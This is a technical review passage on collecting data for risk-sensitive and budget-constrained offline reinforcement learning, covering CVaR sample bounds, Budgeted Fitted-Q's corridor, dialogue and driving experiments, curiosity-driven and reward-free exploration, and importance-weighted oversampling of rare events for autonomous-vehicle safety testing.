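A simulator hides how hard it is to reach the critical states. In *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Wang and Huang (2022) study per-step CVaR with online episodes and construct a chain of states in which the choice of action matters only at the end. If each step continues along the chain with probability 0.1, a chain of five states reaches its last state once in 10,000 episodes. An average would give that state almost no weight. But per-step CVaR with τ = 0.05 counts only the worst outcomes at each step, which here are the ones that continue along the chain, so the quality of the whole policy depends on what it does in a state that rarely appears in the data. Adaptive collection, which works well with the locked doors, does not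 help here because reaching the end depends on chance rather than on the agent's choices.

The following amounts of data suffice, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features that describe a state-action pair, and w is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches a given state at a given step.

| Source | CVaR applied to | Access | Sufficient data |
|---|---|---|---|
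| Wang and colleagues | total return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | online | SA/(τε²) episodes if returns are continuous, otherwise SA/(τ²ε²) |
| Zhao and colleagues | total return | online | H⁷A²d⁴/(τ²ε²) episodes |
| Du and colleagues | each step | online | H³S²A/(τ²ε²) episodes, times the smaller of 1/w and 1/τ^(H−1) |
| Deng and colleagues | each step | simulator | SA/((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²) samples |

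None of these four results covers a fixed batch, where poor coverage increases the number of episodes needed. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) covers the offline case for a different measure of risk, entropic risk. This measure scores a random return X as −(1/λ) ln E[e^(−λX)], so a larger λ gives bad outcomes more weight. The paper shows that the number of transitions needed in the worst case grows in proportion to a version of the coverage ratio and exponentially in λ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 multiplies its lower bound by about 200. The paper also cites upper and lower bounds for offline learning in finite episodes under "optimized certainty equivalents", a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

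The upper bound Bahrami and colleagues prove for their algorithm has one more factor, the inverse of the frequency with which the best policy visits its rarest state. Their lower bound lacks this factor, so it remains open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

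## Exploring for reward compared with exploring across risk budgets

An adaptive collector's goal affects what the batch contains. Carrara and colleagues tested how much this matters for a learner with a cost budget. They had one collector explore for reward alone and another explore under many budgets, collected the same number of transitions with each, and trained the same offline algorithm on each batch.

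Both collectors use ε-greedy exploration. At each step the agent acts at random with probability ε, and otherwise follows the greedy policy, the best it has learned so far. As ε falls, the agent's behaviour shifts from random to greedy. The risk-neutral collector learns its greedy policy with Fitted-Q, a standard offline algorithm that maximises expected reward and ignores cost. The risk-sensitive collector uses a greedy policy that takes a budget as an input, and it starts each episode with a budget drawn uniformly from the permitted range.

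The ideal batch would come from the optimal policy. That policy is unknown before training, so the risk-sensitive collector uses its latest approximation of it. Carrara and colleagues justify this strategy by intuition, arguing that the learner needs experience of a wide variety of risk levels. They added this explanation after a NeurIPS referee objected that the draft described the strategy without making clear why it was needed.

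### How Budgeted Fitted-Q learns from a batch

Fitted-Q repeatedly fits a regression model to targets, one for each recorded transition. Each target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current estimates. After each fit, the algorithm recomputes the targets with the new model.

Budgeted Fitted-Q keeps this loop but estimates two values for each choice, the expected total reward Q_r and the expected total cost Q_c. It also treats the budget as part of the problem. The agent's state becomes a pair (s, β), and its decision becomes a pair (a, β_a), where β_a is the budget it will have in the next state. For a transition with reward r, cost c and next state s′, the two targets are

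r + γ Σ π(a′, β′ | s′, β_a) Q_r(s′, a′, β′)

c + γ Σ π(a′, β′ | s′, β_a) Q_c(s′, a′, β′),

where the sums run over all actions and next budgets available in s′, and π is the current greedy policy.

In ordinary Fitted-Q, the greedy policy takes the action with the highest value. Here it picks the random mixture of available choices that has the highest average Q_r while keeping the average Q_c at or below β. If several mixtures tie, it picks the one with the lowest average Q_c.

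A plot makes this problem easy to solve. Put expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis, and draw each choice as a point. In the two-corridor example used earlier, the safe corridor is at (0, 4) and the risky one at (0.05, 10). Tossing a weighted coin between them can reach any point on the line segment that joins them. With a budget of β = 0.01, the share of the risky corridor is

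p = (0.01 − 0) / (0.05 − 0) = 0.2,

the same mixture as before, with an average reward of 5.2.

If the building has a third corridor at (0.08, 9), the algorithm discards it because it has a higher cost and a lower reward than the risky corridor. A third corridor at (0.02, 5) has a lower cost than the risky one, but it is still useless because mixing the original two at an average cost of 0.02 gives an average reward of 6.4. A third corridor at (0.02, 7) lies above the line joining the original two. The best policy at β = 0.01 then splits its trips evenly between the safe corridor and the new one, for an average reward of 5.5, and never takes the risky one. In general, the useful choices are the corners of the upper edge of the convex hull, which is the smallest convex shape containing all the points. The algorithm finds the two neighbouring corners whose costs lie on either side of β and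 mixes them.

The next budget β_a depends on which corridor the agent draws. Suppose crashes can only happen some way down the risky corridor. An agent that draws the risky corridor at the entrance continues with a budget of 0.05, the expected cost of crossing it, and an agent that draws the safe corridor continues with 0. The agent draws the risky corridor on one trip in five, so the average budget is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, as required, but those trips proceed with five times the original budget. Only the average cost has to respect the budget, which answers a referee of Carrara and colleagues who asked how a budget could lie between the costs of two actions when every action ought to respect it. An operator who sets β = 0.01 therefore controls the crash rate over many trips, some of which will be much riskier than others.

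If the budget is larger than the cost of every corner, the agent takes the choice with the highest reward. When β is below every estimated cost, no two corners lie on either side of it, and the published pseudo-code again returns the highest-reward choice. The theory excludes this case by considering only feasible budgets, those for which some policy has an expected cost of at most β. (An earlier version of the paper by Carrara and colleagues mistakenly prints "at least β", which the proceedings version corrects.) Estimation error can still produce the case. If the network estimates the cost of the safe corridor at 0.001 and the operator sets a budget of 0, every choice appears to exceed the budget, and a literal implementation would send the agent down the risky corridor. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost would be a simple safeguard.

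A single neural network estimates both values for all actions. The budget is a single number, so it has its own small input layer to keep a long state description from outweighing it. Computing the targets is the slow part. The experiments use a grid of 101 budgets from 0 to 1, so a task with five actions has 505 points to consider at each next state. A batch of 10,000 transitions produces about five million points per round of regression, and Carrara and colleagues spread this work over several processors.

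### Why convergence is unproven

With exact values and γ below 1, the update in ordinary Fitted-Q is a contraction. Applying it to two sets of estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same estimates from any starting point.

The budgeted update lacks this property, as Carrara and colleagues prove with a counterexample. In it, two sets of estimates differ only in their costs, by a small amount ε. In the first set, an unrewarding action has cost 0 and a high-reward action has cost ε. In the second, the same actions have costs ε and 2ε. An agent with a budget of ε can take the high-reward action under the first set but only the unrewarding one under the second. The resulting reward targets differ by 1 however small ε is, so repeated updates might never settle, or might settle on different answers from different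 starting points.

The published paper includes a theorem that restores the guarantee for a restricted class of value functions. For any two choices in the same state, the difference in reward must satisfy

|Q_r(1) − Q_r(2)| ≤ L |Q_c(1) − Q_c(2)|, with L < 1/γ − 1.

At γ = 0.9, one extra unit of cost can therefore add at most 0.11 units of reward. In the two-corridor example, 0.05 units of cost add 6 units of reward, a rate of 120. Measuring reward in larger units would lower that rate, but the condition also requires any two choices with the same cost to have the same reward. A maze breaks this requirement for every L if the agent can step either towards or away from a reward at no safety cost. At γ = 1, which two of the three experiments use, L would have to be negative, and no two choices with different values can satisfy that. Carrara and colleagues describe the assumptions as strong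 in their slides, which seems fair.

The evidence for convergence is therefore empirical. Carrara and colleagues report that the estimates settled in their experiments, and they suggest regularising the network to keep its value functions smooth. A limit on episode length also gives some protection. In the dialogue task described below, an episode lasts at most ten turns and the state includes the turn number. The value of the last turn depends on nothing later, and the value of each earlier turn depends only on the turn after it, so ten rounds of exact updates would settle every value. A task with no fixed end lacks this protection, and approximation by a neural network can introduce errors in either case.

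### The collection procedure line by line

The risk-sensitive procedure is Algorithm 3 in the proceedings and Algorithm 4 in the earlier version. It runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty batch.
2. Divide the collection into mini-batches and repeat steps 3 to 10 for each one.
3. Share the episodes among several processors. The greedy policy stays fixed within a mini-batch, so the processors don't need to coordinate.
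4. At the start of each episode, draw a budget β uniformly from the permitted range.
5. At each step, update ε according to a schedule and draw a random number z between 0 and 1.
6. If z is below ε, explore by drawing a random action a and next budget β_a from a distribution whose average next budget is at most β.
7. Otherwise, draw a and β_a from the greedy policy for the current state and budget.
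8. Add the state, β, a, β_a, the reward, the cost and the next state to the batch.
9. Replace β with β_a, and return to step 5 unless the episode has ended.
10. After the last episode of the mini-batch, run Budgeted Fitted-Q on the whole batch so far to obtain a new greedy policy.
11. After the last mini-batch, return the batch.

Step 6 restricts the random policy's choice of next budget but not the cost of its action. If β is 0.2 and the possible next budgets are 0 and 1, the policy may choose 1 with a probability of at most 0.2. If β is 0, the next budget must be 0, but the agent may still take any action, including one that incurs a cost immediately. Random steps are most frequent early on, and the first greedy policies are based on very little data, so the budgets do not limit the harm done during collection.

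Another referee asked Carrara and colleagues whether the risk incurred during training mattered. They judge a batch by the policy it produces, without counting the risk taken to collect it. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash hurts no one. "Risk-sensitive" describes the variety of risk levels in the data, and a reader who takes it to mean "cautious" could cause damage by running the procedure on a physical robot.

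Each run of Budgeted Fitted-Q is offline, but the data is collected online. A newly trained policy collects each mini-batch after the first, so ten mini-batches require running nine intermediate policies in the environment before anyone has checked them. An organisation that must approve each logging policy would probably want fewer, larger mini-batches.

### Choosing the range of budgets

Drawing budgets uniformly does not guarantee an even spread of behaviour. In the two-corridor example, the greedy policy takes the risky corridor with probability β/0.05 for budgets up to 0.05 and always takes it for larger ones. The following figures assume that the collector has already learned the correct values, and they leave out its random steps:

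| Range of starting budgets | Share of episodes in the risky corridor | Coverage ratio of the best policy at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 75% | 3.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 97.5% | 32 |

The first range reproduces the evenly split batch, which suits every budget fairly well. With the third range, 95% of the draws exceed the cost of the riskiest behaviour available, so nearly all episodes look like those of a risk-neutral collector. The upper end of the range should therefore be close to the expected cost of the most rewarding policy. A designer rarely knows that cost beforehand but could estimate it from the first mini-batches and adjust the range.

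Rayan, de los Santos Verrijp and colleagues argue in *Spend Smart, Learn Fast* that drawing starting budgets uniformly at random wastes episodes on budgets that are infeasible or uninformative. They propose scheduling the budgets instead.

### The corridors experiment

Carrara and colleagues compare the two collectors in a small maze they designed for the comparison. One corridor has high rewards and high costs, and the other has low rewards and no cost. In both, the outermost cell holds the largest reward, so a collector has to reach that cell to learn how much reward the corridor offers.

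The maze measures 7 by 6. The agent's position is continuous, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 disturbs its movement in each direction. Episodes last nine steps. In the settings published by Carrara and colleagues, each collector gathered 5,000 transitions in ten mini-batches, which is about 555 full episodes. The experiment used four random seeds for each collector and 1,000 test runs. Both collectors' data went to the same final learner, Budgeted Fitted-Q, so the experiment compares the batches.

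Almost all of the risk-neutral batch came from the risky corridor. The policy trained on it did badly at low budgets, where it needed the safe corridor. The risk-sensitive batch covered both corridors well, and its policy did well at all budgets. This policy took the safe corridor at low budgets and gradually switched to the risky one as the budget rose. The gradual switch depends on mixing, since a deterministic policy would have to pick one corridor.

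The risk-neutral collector also began with random actions, but it missed the safe corridor because a random walk in a maze tends to stay near the start. If reaching the far end took six correct moves in a row with four options each, only one random walk in 4,096 would succeed. Most of the data from deep inside a corridor must therefore come from greedy steps, which the reward-seeking policy did not direct into the safe corridor. Random actions would have been enough in a problem with a single choice between two corridors. A collector whose ε fell steadily from 1 to 0 would choose at random in half of its episodes on average, and so take the safe corridor in a quarter of all episodes.

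### How budgets were attached to the risk-neutral data

Budgeted Fitted-Q needs a budget for every transition, but the risk-neutral collector had none to record. If the risk-neutral data had lacked budgets, or had included only large ones, that alone could explain the poor results at low budgets, regardless of which parts of the maze the collector had explored.

Carrara and colleagues probably copied each transition several times with different budgets. An earlier workshop paper, *A Fitted-Q Algorithm for Budgeted MDPs* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2018), suggests duplicating every transition with budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The project page of Carrara and colleagues lists these eleven values under a setting called "beta for duplication" for both collectors in the corridors, and leaves the setting blank for the other two tasks. With eleven copies of each transition, either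 batch would provide 55,000 training examples.

Such copies are valid data because the budget is only a number the agent tracks, so a step into a given cell has the same reward, cost and outcome under any budget. If both collectors' data went through this process, the risk-neutral batch had a full set of budgets and lacked only the states in the safe corridor. That supports the explanation Carrara and colleagues give. The same process allows logs from human drivers, which contain no budgets, to train this kind of policy as long as they record the cost.

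### What the corridors can and cannot show

The result shows that exploring across risk budgets can collect behaviour that a strict budget requires and that exploring for reward can miss. It is unknown how often this happens outside the maze, which Carrara and colleagues designed to show this difference. The maze has a strong pull towards one corridor and a safe alternative that only a deliberate collector would explore.

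The experiment also has only four seeds per collector. The 1,000 test runs measure each trained policy's performance precisely, but they don't measure how the results would vary with another batch of data. A standard 95% interval from four values extends 1.6 standard deviations to either side of their mean, so the experiment can reveal a large effect but can't measure its size well.

The neural network also trained for 1,000 epochs on the risk-sensitive batch but 5,000 on the risk-neutral one. Longer training might have helped the risk-neutral policy fit its data or made it overconfident about cells missing from that data, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The published settings also give the budget grid only for the risk-sensitive arm. Repeating both arms with identical settings would take little compute in a maze this small.

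Even with identical settings, the collectors differ in several ways. The risk-sensitive one draws random starting budgets, follows a greedy policy that accounts for cost, and restricts its random choices of next budget. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences, and it omits some obvious alternatives. A collector that maximised reward minus a weighted cost, with the weight varied between episodes, might have covered both corridors. So might a curiosity-driven collector, which seeks out unfamiliar states.

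The 2018 experiments by Carrara and colleagues suggest that good coverage matters more than how the collector achieves it. They generated 30 worlds of 10 by 10 cells, with holes in a quarter of the cells. Reaching the far corner gave a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gave a cost of 1. The simulator could start the agent anywhere, so the batch involved no exploration and covered all actions at 400 evenly spaced positions. The learned policy stayed within every budget up to 0.67 and used nearly all of it. Larger budgets made no difference because the agent had no use for more risk. Drawing budgets during collection may therefore be unnecessary when a simulator can place the agent in any state. The procedure is more useful when the agent has to travel to the states being recorded.

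The corridors experiment also did not test learning from a batch without dangerous experience. The risk-neutral batch contained plenty of costly experience but lacked the safe alternative. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a learner trained only on safe behaviour will fail to recognise hazards. Such a learner may well fail, but showing this would require a batch confined to the safe corridor, and neither collector produced one.

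### Budgets in dialogue and driving

Carrara and colleagues ran two further experiments using the risk-sensitive batch in larger tasks, comparing Budgeted Fitted-Q with an older approach that subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and trains a separate policy for each weight. Neither experiment includes a risk-neutral batch, so they add no evidence about which way of collecting data is better, but they do show how closely a policy trained on risk-sensitive data keeps to its budget.

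In the first task, a spoken dialogue system fills in a form with three entries, such as the area, price range and cuisine for a restaurant booking. It can ask the user to speak or to type on a keypad. It misunderstands 60% of spoken answers. Typed answers are always correct, but each keypad request carries a 25% chance that the user hangs up, which counts as a cost of 1. Always making two keypad requests would lose 44% of users, and always making three would lose 58%, so a budget of 0.5 falls between the two.

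Each batch had 5,000 transitions, and the experiment used six seeds. The learned policies respected all budgets. In a sample conversation with a budget of 0, the system never used the keypad, kept asking for the entry with the lowest confidence, and ran out of turns. With a budget of 0.5, it began with spoken questions and switched to the keypad when uncertainty remained, and the user hung up at the third request. Both outcomes are consistent with the budgets, since a budget of 0.5 allows half of the users to hang up.

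The second task is driving on a two-lane road with slower cars ahead and oncoming traffic in the other lane. The reward is proportional to speed. The cost reflects the share of the episode the car spends in the oncoming lane and does not count collisions. The batch had 10,000 transitions, and the experiment used ten seeds with 150 test runs.

Here the policy exceeded its strictest budget, β = 0, with an average cost of about 0.1. Carrara and colleagues interpret the cost as a proportion of time, so a car that was not allowed in the oncoming lane spent about a tenth of the episode there. The true share would be higher if the reported cost is discounted, since γ was 0.9 in this task. In their descriptions of sample drives, however, the car with a budget of 0 stays in its lane and drives slowly. A few recorded drives are evidently a poor check on a budget, because the violation appears only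 in the average over many runs.

The cause is an underestimate of Q_c. Carrara and colleagues suggest that it could come from using single recorded outcomes in place of averages over all possible next states, or from the network's approximation error. The greedy policy probably makes such errors worse because it selects rewarding actions whose estimated cost fits the budget, and an action is more likely to fit when the network underestimates its cost. Varying the budget during collection does not correct this bias, and a budget of 0 leaves no margin for it.

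Budgeted Fitted-Q performed almost as well as the older approach in both tasks, with one training run instead of ten, and its results varied less between seeds. It also needs no search over weights, which is an advantage for offline use. With fixed weights, the designer must find out which expected cost each weight leads to, and the standard way is to run each policy in the environment. This search can be awkward. In the 2018 experiments by Carrara and colleagues, weights of 10 or less produced very risky policies, weights of 100 or more produced very safe ones, and no weight they tried came close to a failure rate of 0.3. A budgeted policy takes the budget as an input instead, although the driving result shows that someone still has to check whether the policy stays within the budget.

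### Scheduled budgets in later work

Rayan and colleagues, a group of master's students in Eindhoven, reused the risk-sensitive procedure in 2025 on versions of the driving and dialogue tasks. They did not repeat the corridors comparison. Instead, they compared uniform starting budgets with schedules that move from strict to relaxed budgets over the course of training, or from relaxed to strict. Their main results include the following:

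| Starting budgets | Driving: average return | Driving: violation rate | Dialogue: average return | Dialogue: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 5.24 | 53% | 39.6 | 6% |
| Strict to relaxed, linear | 5.21 | 60% | 44.8 | 56% |
| Strict to relaxed, exponential | 5.49 | 60% | 39.7 | 38% |
| Relaxed to strict, linear | 5.39 | 53% | 38.6 | 6% |
| Relaxed to strict, exponential | 4.82 | 53% | 37.6 | 25% |

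The violation rate appears to be the share of tested budgets that the policy exceeded on average, since the driving figures are multiples of one fifteenth and the dialogue figures are multiples of one sixteenth. If so, with uniform draws the policy exceeded about eight of fifteen budgets in driving and one of sixteen in dialogue. This matches the 2019 results, in which the policy stayed within budget in dialogue but not in driving. The driving costs are not directly comparable, because Rayan and colleagues also penalise collisions.

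They conclude that starting with strict budgets generally works better because the agent learns safe behaviour first. The dialogue results support this for reward, which rose 13% under the linear schedule, but the violation rate also rose from 6% to 56%. No schedule had a lower violation rate than uniform draws in either task, so these results give little reason to abandon uniform draws if the main concern is staying within the budget. The tables don't report the spread between seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

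Rayan and colleagues also tested a local form of the copying method, in which each transition appears seven times with budgets within 0.12 of the scheduled one. With the linear relaxed-to-strict schedule in driving, this reduced the average overshoot on the violated budgets from 0.168 to 0.131, while the average return fell only from 5.42 to 5.39. The share of violated budgets stayed at 53%.

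## Exploring for coverage or for rare events

Both collectors that Carrara and colleagues compared followed a reward, one of them within a budget. A collector can also ignore the reward and try to visit everything, which helps when a batch would otherwise miss a whole region. Or it can use a simulator to make accidents more frequent, which helps when a region is easy to reach but accidents there are too rare to measure.

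### Curiosity-driven collection

A curiosity-driven collector replaces the task's reward with a bonus for reaching states that a model predicts badly. One common bonus, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The weights of one are random and never change, and it turns each state s into a list of numbers f(s). The other network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers for the states the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared error

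‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The numbers are arbitrary, but f̂ reproduces them well only near states it has trained on, so its error is large in unfamiliar states. The agent visits those states to earn the bonus, f̂ trains on them, the bonus shrinks, and the agent moves on.

Some other bonuses measure the error in predicting the next state. Endrawis, Leibovich and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficient Self-Supervised Data Collection for Offline Robot Learning* that random noise can distort these bonuses. On a slippery floor, the agent's next position stays unpredictable however often it slips, so the bonus may never fall to zero. Random network distillation largely avoids this problem because f(s) is fixed for each state.

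In *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2022) tested how useful curiosity-driven data is to an offline learner. In Explore2Offline, their procedure, a collector first explores without seeing any reward. The experimenters then compute a chosen task's reward for every recorded transition and train an offline algorithm on the labelled data. They compared seven collectors: one that acted at random, four curiosity-driven agents with different bonuses, and two that used a learned model to plan routes to unfamiliar states. An agent that learned online from the task's reward served as a reference.

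The 14 tasks involved catching a ball in a cup, turning an object with a finger, reaching with an arm, and standing or walking. Half were harder versions with restricted starting positions or targets, or sparser rewards. Each batch had up to five million transitions, and scores could reach about 1,000. The averages below are over the published scores for the largest batches:

| Collector | Average of 14 tasks | Catching, harder version | Walking, standard version |
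|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 494 | 0 | 147 |
| Weakest curiosity bonus on average | 364 | 882 | 60 |
| Random network distillation | 561 | 927 | 84 |
| Random network distillation with planning | 624 | 939 | 97 |
| Online agent with the task's reward | 935 | 974 | 978 |

Random actions beat one of the six curiosity-driven collectors on average and came within 50 points of three others. In the harder catching task, however, random actions never produced anything useful, while all six collectors led to scores above 880. Every collector that ignored the reward did poorly on walking, where the best score among them was 446. A falling body passes through many unfamiliar poses, so these collectors probably kept gathering new data that didn't help the learner walk.

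With fewer than 100,000 transitions, curiosity had little advantage over random actions. The offline algorithm also ran only three times on each batch, and repeated runs on the same batch don't show how much the scores would vary with a new batch from the same collector.

None of the 14 tasks had a safety cost. Lambert and colleagues suggest that a planning collector could ideally foresee damaging states and avoid them, but they did not measure damage. Their relabelling step would work for a cost as well as a reward, provided the recorded states show whether harm occurred, so it would suit a designer who has not yet chosen a safety rule. In two environments, curiosity-driven data sometimes worked better for a new goal than data collected for a slightly different goal, although the benefit was less clear in three others.

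Endrawis and colleagues point out that an ordinary curiosity-driven agent wastes time in familiar states while its policy slowly adapts to the changing bonus. This is a problem when the size of the dataset is fixed in advance. Their collector instead picks the most novel state from a sample of past experience, travels there using a policy trained to reach any given state, and then picks another target.

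They first tested this on an object that moves and rotates in an image, with 84 × 84 × 12 = 84,672 possible states. Coverage from random exploration plateaued, so more random data would not have extended it much. The novelty-seeking collector visited fewer distinct states per episode than the random one but far more that were new to the batch. Choosing targets at random did worse than acting at random, so the benefit came from choosing novel targets. They also report better downstream learning for a simulated robot arm handling a cube.

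### Reward-free exploration

Curiosity offers no guarantee that the batch will be good enough. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, prove one for problems with a limited number of states. Their method works as follows:

1. For each state and each step of an episode, set an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. Run an existing online algorithm on this reward and keep the policies it produces.
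2. Change each policy so that it chooses an action uniformly at random in its target state.
3. Repeatedly draw one of these policies at random, run it for an episode, and add the episode to the batch.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the batch. When someone supplies a reward, compute a policy for it without collecting more data.

The theorem limits the coverage ratio of any policy to 2SAH, for S states, A actions and H steps. This limit applies to every state that some policy can reach at a given step with probability at least δ. In the corridor with ten locked doors, the limit is 2 × 11 × 4 × 10 = 880. A batch collected with random keys has a ratio of about a million for the policy that opens every door.

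Up to logarithmic factors and a lower-order term, H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best for any reward function, and for any number of them. If the reward were known in advance, the number of episodes would need to grow only in proportion to S, so not knowing it adds a factor of S to the number of episodes.

A safety cost c can replace the reward in this theorem, for example as 1 − c. The same batch then yields the safest policy, the most rewarding one, and the best policy for any weighted combination. A cost budget requires one more step because the best policy within it may be a mixture that isn't the unique optimum for any weighting. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) gives an algorithm that computes a policy for some set of weights, runs it for one episode, adjusts the weights according to the outcome,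 and repeats. The final policy is an equal mixture of all the computed policies. It comes within ε of the best objective value and of satisfying the constraints.

With only a few objectives, the extra factor is roughly the number of objectives instead of S. The adjustment still requires new episodes, so the method isn't fully offline. An offline learner could probably estimate the outcomes from the batch, which covers every policy well, but the theorem assumes real episodes.

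The first step of reward-free exploration is a serious safety drawback. If one of the states is "the car has left the road", the algorithm trains policies to leave the road as often as possible, and the third step runs them. This is harmless in a simulator, but no fleet operator would allow it on a public road.

The guarantee also doesn't cover states that every policy rarely reaches. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at δ = ε/(2SH²). In the locked corridor with ε = 0.1, the collector may ignore a state that no policy reaches more than once in 22,000 episodes. Such a state can't change an expected total much when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But if a fatal crash has a cost of 1,000, dividing all costs by 1,000 to fit that range means dividing ε by 1,000 too, which increases the required number of episodes at least a millionfold. The guarantee doesn't extend to CVaR applied at every step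 either, which can depend heavily on states that have little effect on an expected total.

Later work handles problems with too many states to list by assuming that transitions and rewards are linear in known features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) rewards the agent for visiting state-action pairs it is uncertain about, much as a curiosity bonus does. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) argues that leaving the reward unspecified adds no difficulty in this setting. Its algorithm accepts larger errors in feature directions that are hard to reach, so it also explores rare states less thoroughly. Lambert and colleagues caution that algorithms with such guarantees are hard to extend to large problems that need neural networks.

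### Optimism when the objective is CVaR

*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) extends the optimism of adaptive exploration to CVaR. An agent that chooses a rarely tried action either benefits from its good CVaR or soon collects evidence that its CVaR is not good.

The agent estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action. Let F(x) be the estimated probability that the return is at most x, and n the number of times the agent has tried the action. The optimistic version is

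max(F(x) − c/√n, 0)

for every x below the highest possible return. (Here c is a constant that sets the degree of optimism, not a safety cost.) Lowering F removes probability from the worst outcomes and moves it to the best possible one.

Suppose 25 trials of an action gave a return of 0 five times and 10, the maximum, twenty times. The worst quarter of outcomes consists of the 20% that are zeros and 5% that are tens, so the CVaR at τ = 0.25 is 0.05 × 10 / 0.25 = 2. With c = 0.5, the shift is 0.5/√25 = 0.1, which turns half the zeros into tens and raises the optimistic CVaR to 0.15 × 10 / 0.25 = 6. After 2,500 trials with the same proportions, the shift is 0.01 and the optimistic CVaR falls to 2.4, so the agent chooses the action only if the alternatives are worse.

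Keramati and colleagues prove that, with a large enough c, the estimates for a given policy are optimistic at every risk level with high probability. The proof covers finite problems and the evaluation of a fixed policy. They don't prove how quickly the agent finds the best policy, so the evidence on speed comes from three simulations, each with τ = 0.25 and ten runs:

- **Machine replacement.** The agent moves along a chain of 25 states and can replace a machine at any point. At the end, replacing it costs about 10 with little variation, while keeping it costs 8 on average but varies widely. The best CVaR policy waits until the last state and then replaces the machine. The optimistic agent quickly matched its performance.
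- **HIV treatment.** The agent chooses among four drug combinations every 20 days for 1,000 days. It learned a better policy faster than two methods that explored with occasional random actions.
- **Type 1 diabetes.** The agent chooses an insulin dose after each meal. Keramati and colleagues tuned the settings on one simulated patient and tested them on three others, where the optimistic agent again learned faster.

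In the diabetes simulator they also counted episodes with dangerously high or low blood glucose during learning:

| Simulated patient | Occasional random actions | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Adult 4 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% | 1.7% |

The agent had fewer dangerous episodes because it found a good policy sooner, not because a rule prohibited them. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic, since the agent still has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad.

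They did not train an offline learner on the recorded data, and the data might not suit one. An optimistic agent stops trying an action once it looks worse than another, perhaps after only a few bad outcomes. Those outcomes are enough to reject the action at τ = 0.25 but may be too few to estimate its cost for a safety budget. The harm is also part of the reward, so a designer who needs a separate safety cost would have to record it as well.

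### Oversampling rare events

When harm has a known trigger, such as a gust of wind, a simulator can produce the trigger more often than it occurs in reality. To correct for the difference, importance weighting gives each outcome a weight equal to its true probability divided by its simulated probability.

Suppose a gust hits one crossing in 1,000, and the policy crashes in 40% of gusts and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.0004. If the simulator produces a gust in half of all crossings, 1,000 crossings contain about 500 gusts and 200 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is

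200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0004.

The relative standard error is about 6%. Natural sampling would need about 625,000 crossings for the same precision.

The correction depends on knowing the true frequency of gusts. If gusts really hit one crossing in 500, the estimate is half the correct value, and more simulation won't fix it. The batch must also store the weights. A learner that treats the simulated crossings as ordinary experience would estimate a crash rate of 20%, and with a budget of 0.01 it would reject a policy that is well within the budget.

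*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) presents a learning algorithm that also sets how often a rare event is simulated. The rate starts at one half. The algorithm then estimates how much of each state's value comes from the rare event and how much from normal operation. The larger the rare event's share, the more often the simulator produces it.

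In random problems with ten ordinary states and an event of probability 0.001, a conventional learner had larger errors than the algorithm, even with 2,300 times as many steps of experience. Another test evaluated a policy for building and maintaining a telecommunications network between ten cities, where each link fails about once in four years. The algorithm settled on simulating a failure of each link about every 54 days. Its estimates converged quickly, while the conventional estimates fluctuated widely before eventually reaching the same value.

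The method estimates the value of a fixed policy and does not search for a better one. It also assumes that the agent's actions do not affect whether the event happens. A crash usually depends on what the driver does, so the simulator has to oversample an outside trigger that can lead to crashes, rather than crashes themselves.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues apply importance weighting to dangers that arise from traffic. They train the cars surrounding an automated vehicle to make hostile moves, such as cutting in, at selected moments. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights at every step, which can grow very large. If each of 100 steps had a weight of 1.1, the product would be about 14,000. If only two steps were changed, it would be 1.21, because steps left natural have a weight of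 1.

Training the surrounding cars is difficult because most traffic is uneventful. Feng and colleagues discard states in which no crash is possible within a short time, such as one second, and connect the remaining states as if they were consecutive. In a preliminary task, this removed 99.3% of steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all steps made no progress.

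On a simulated two-lane highway, crashes became about 20,000 times more frequent, so the average crash had a weight of about 1/20,000. The number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% fell substantially:

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
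| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

The surrounding cars were virtual even on the test tracks, so collisions with them damaged nothing. The figures for natural traffic on the tracks are calculations of how many tests would be needed, because running 25 million tests there was not feasible.

Feng and colleagues also found that when the surrounding cars learned from data collected by their own latest policy, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. They therefore kept the collecting policy fixed during training. They did not use the data or the tests to train the automated vehicle's own policy, and they left using near misses for training to future work.

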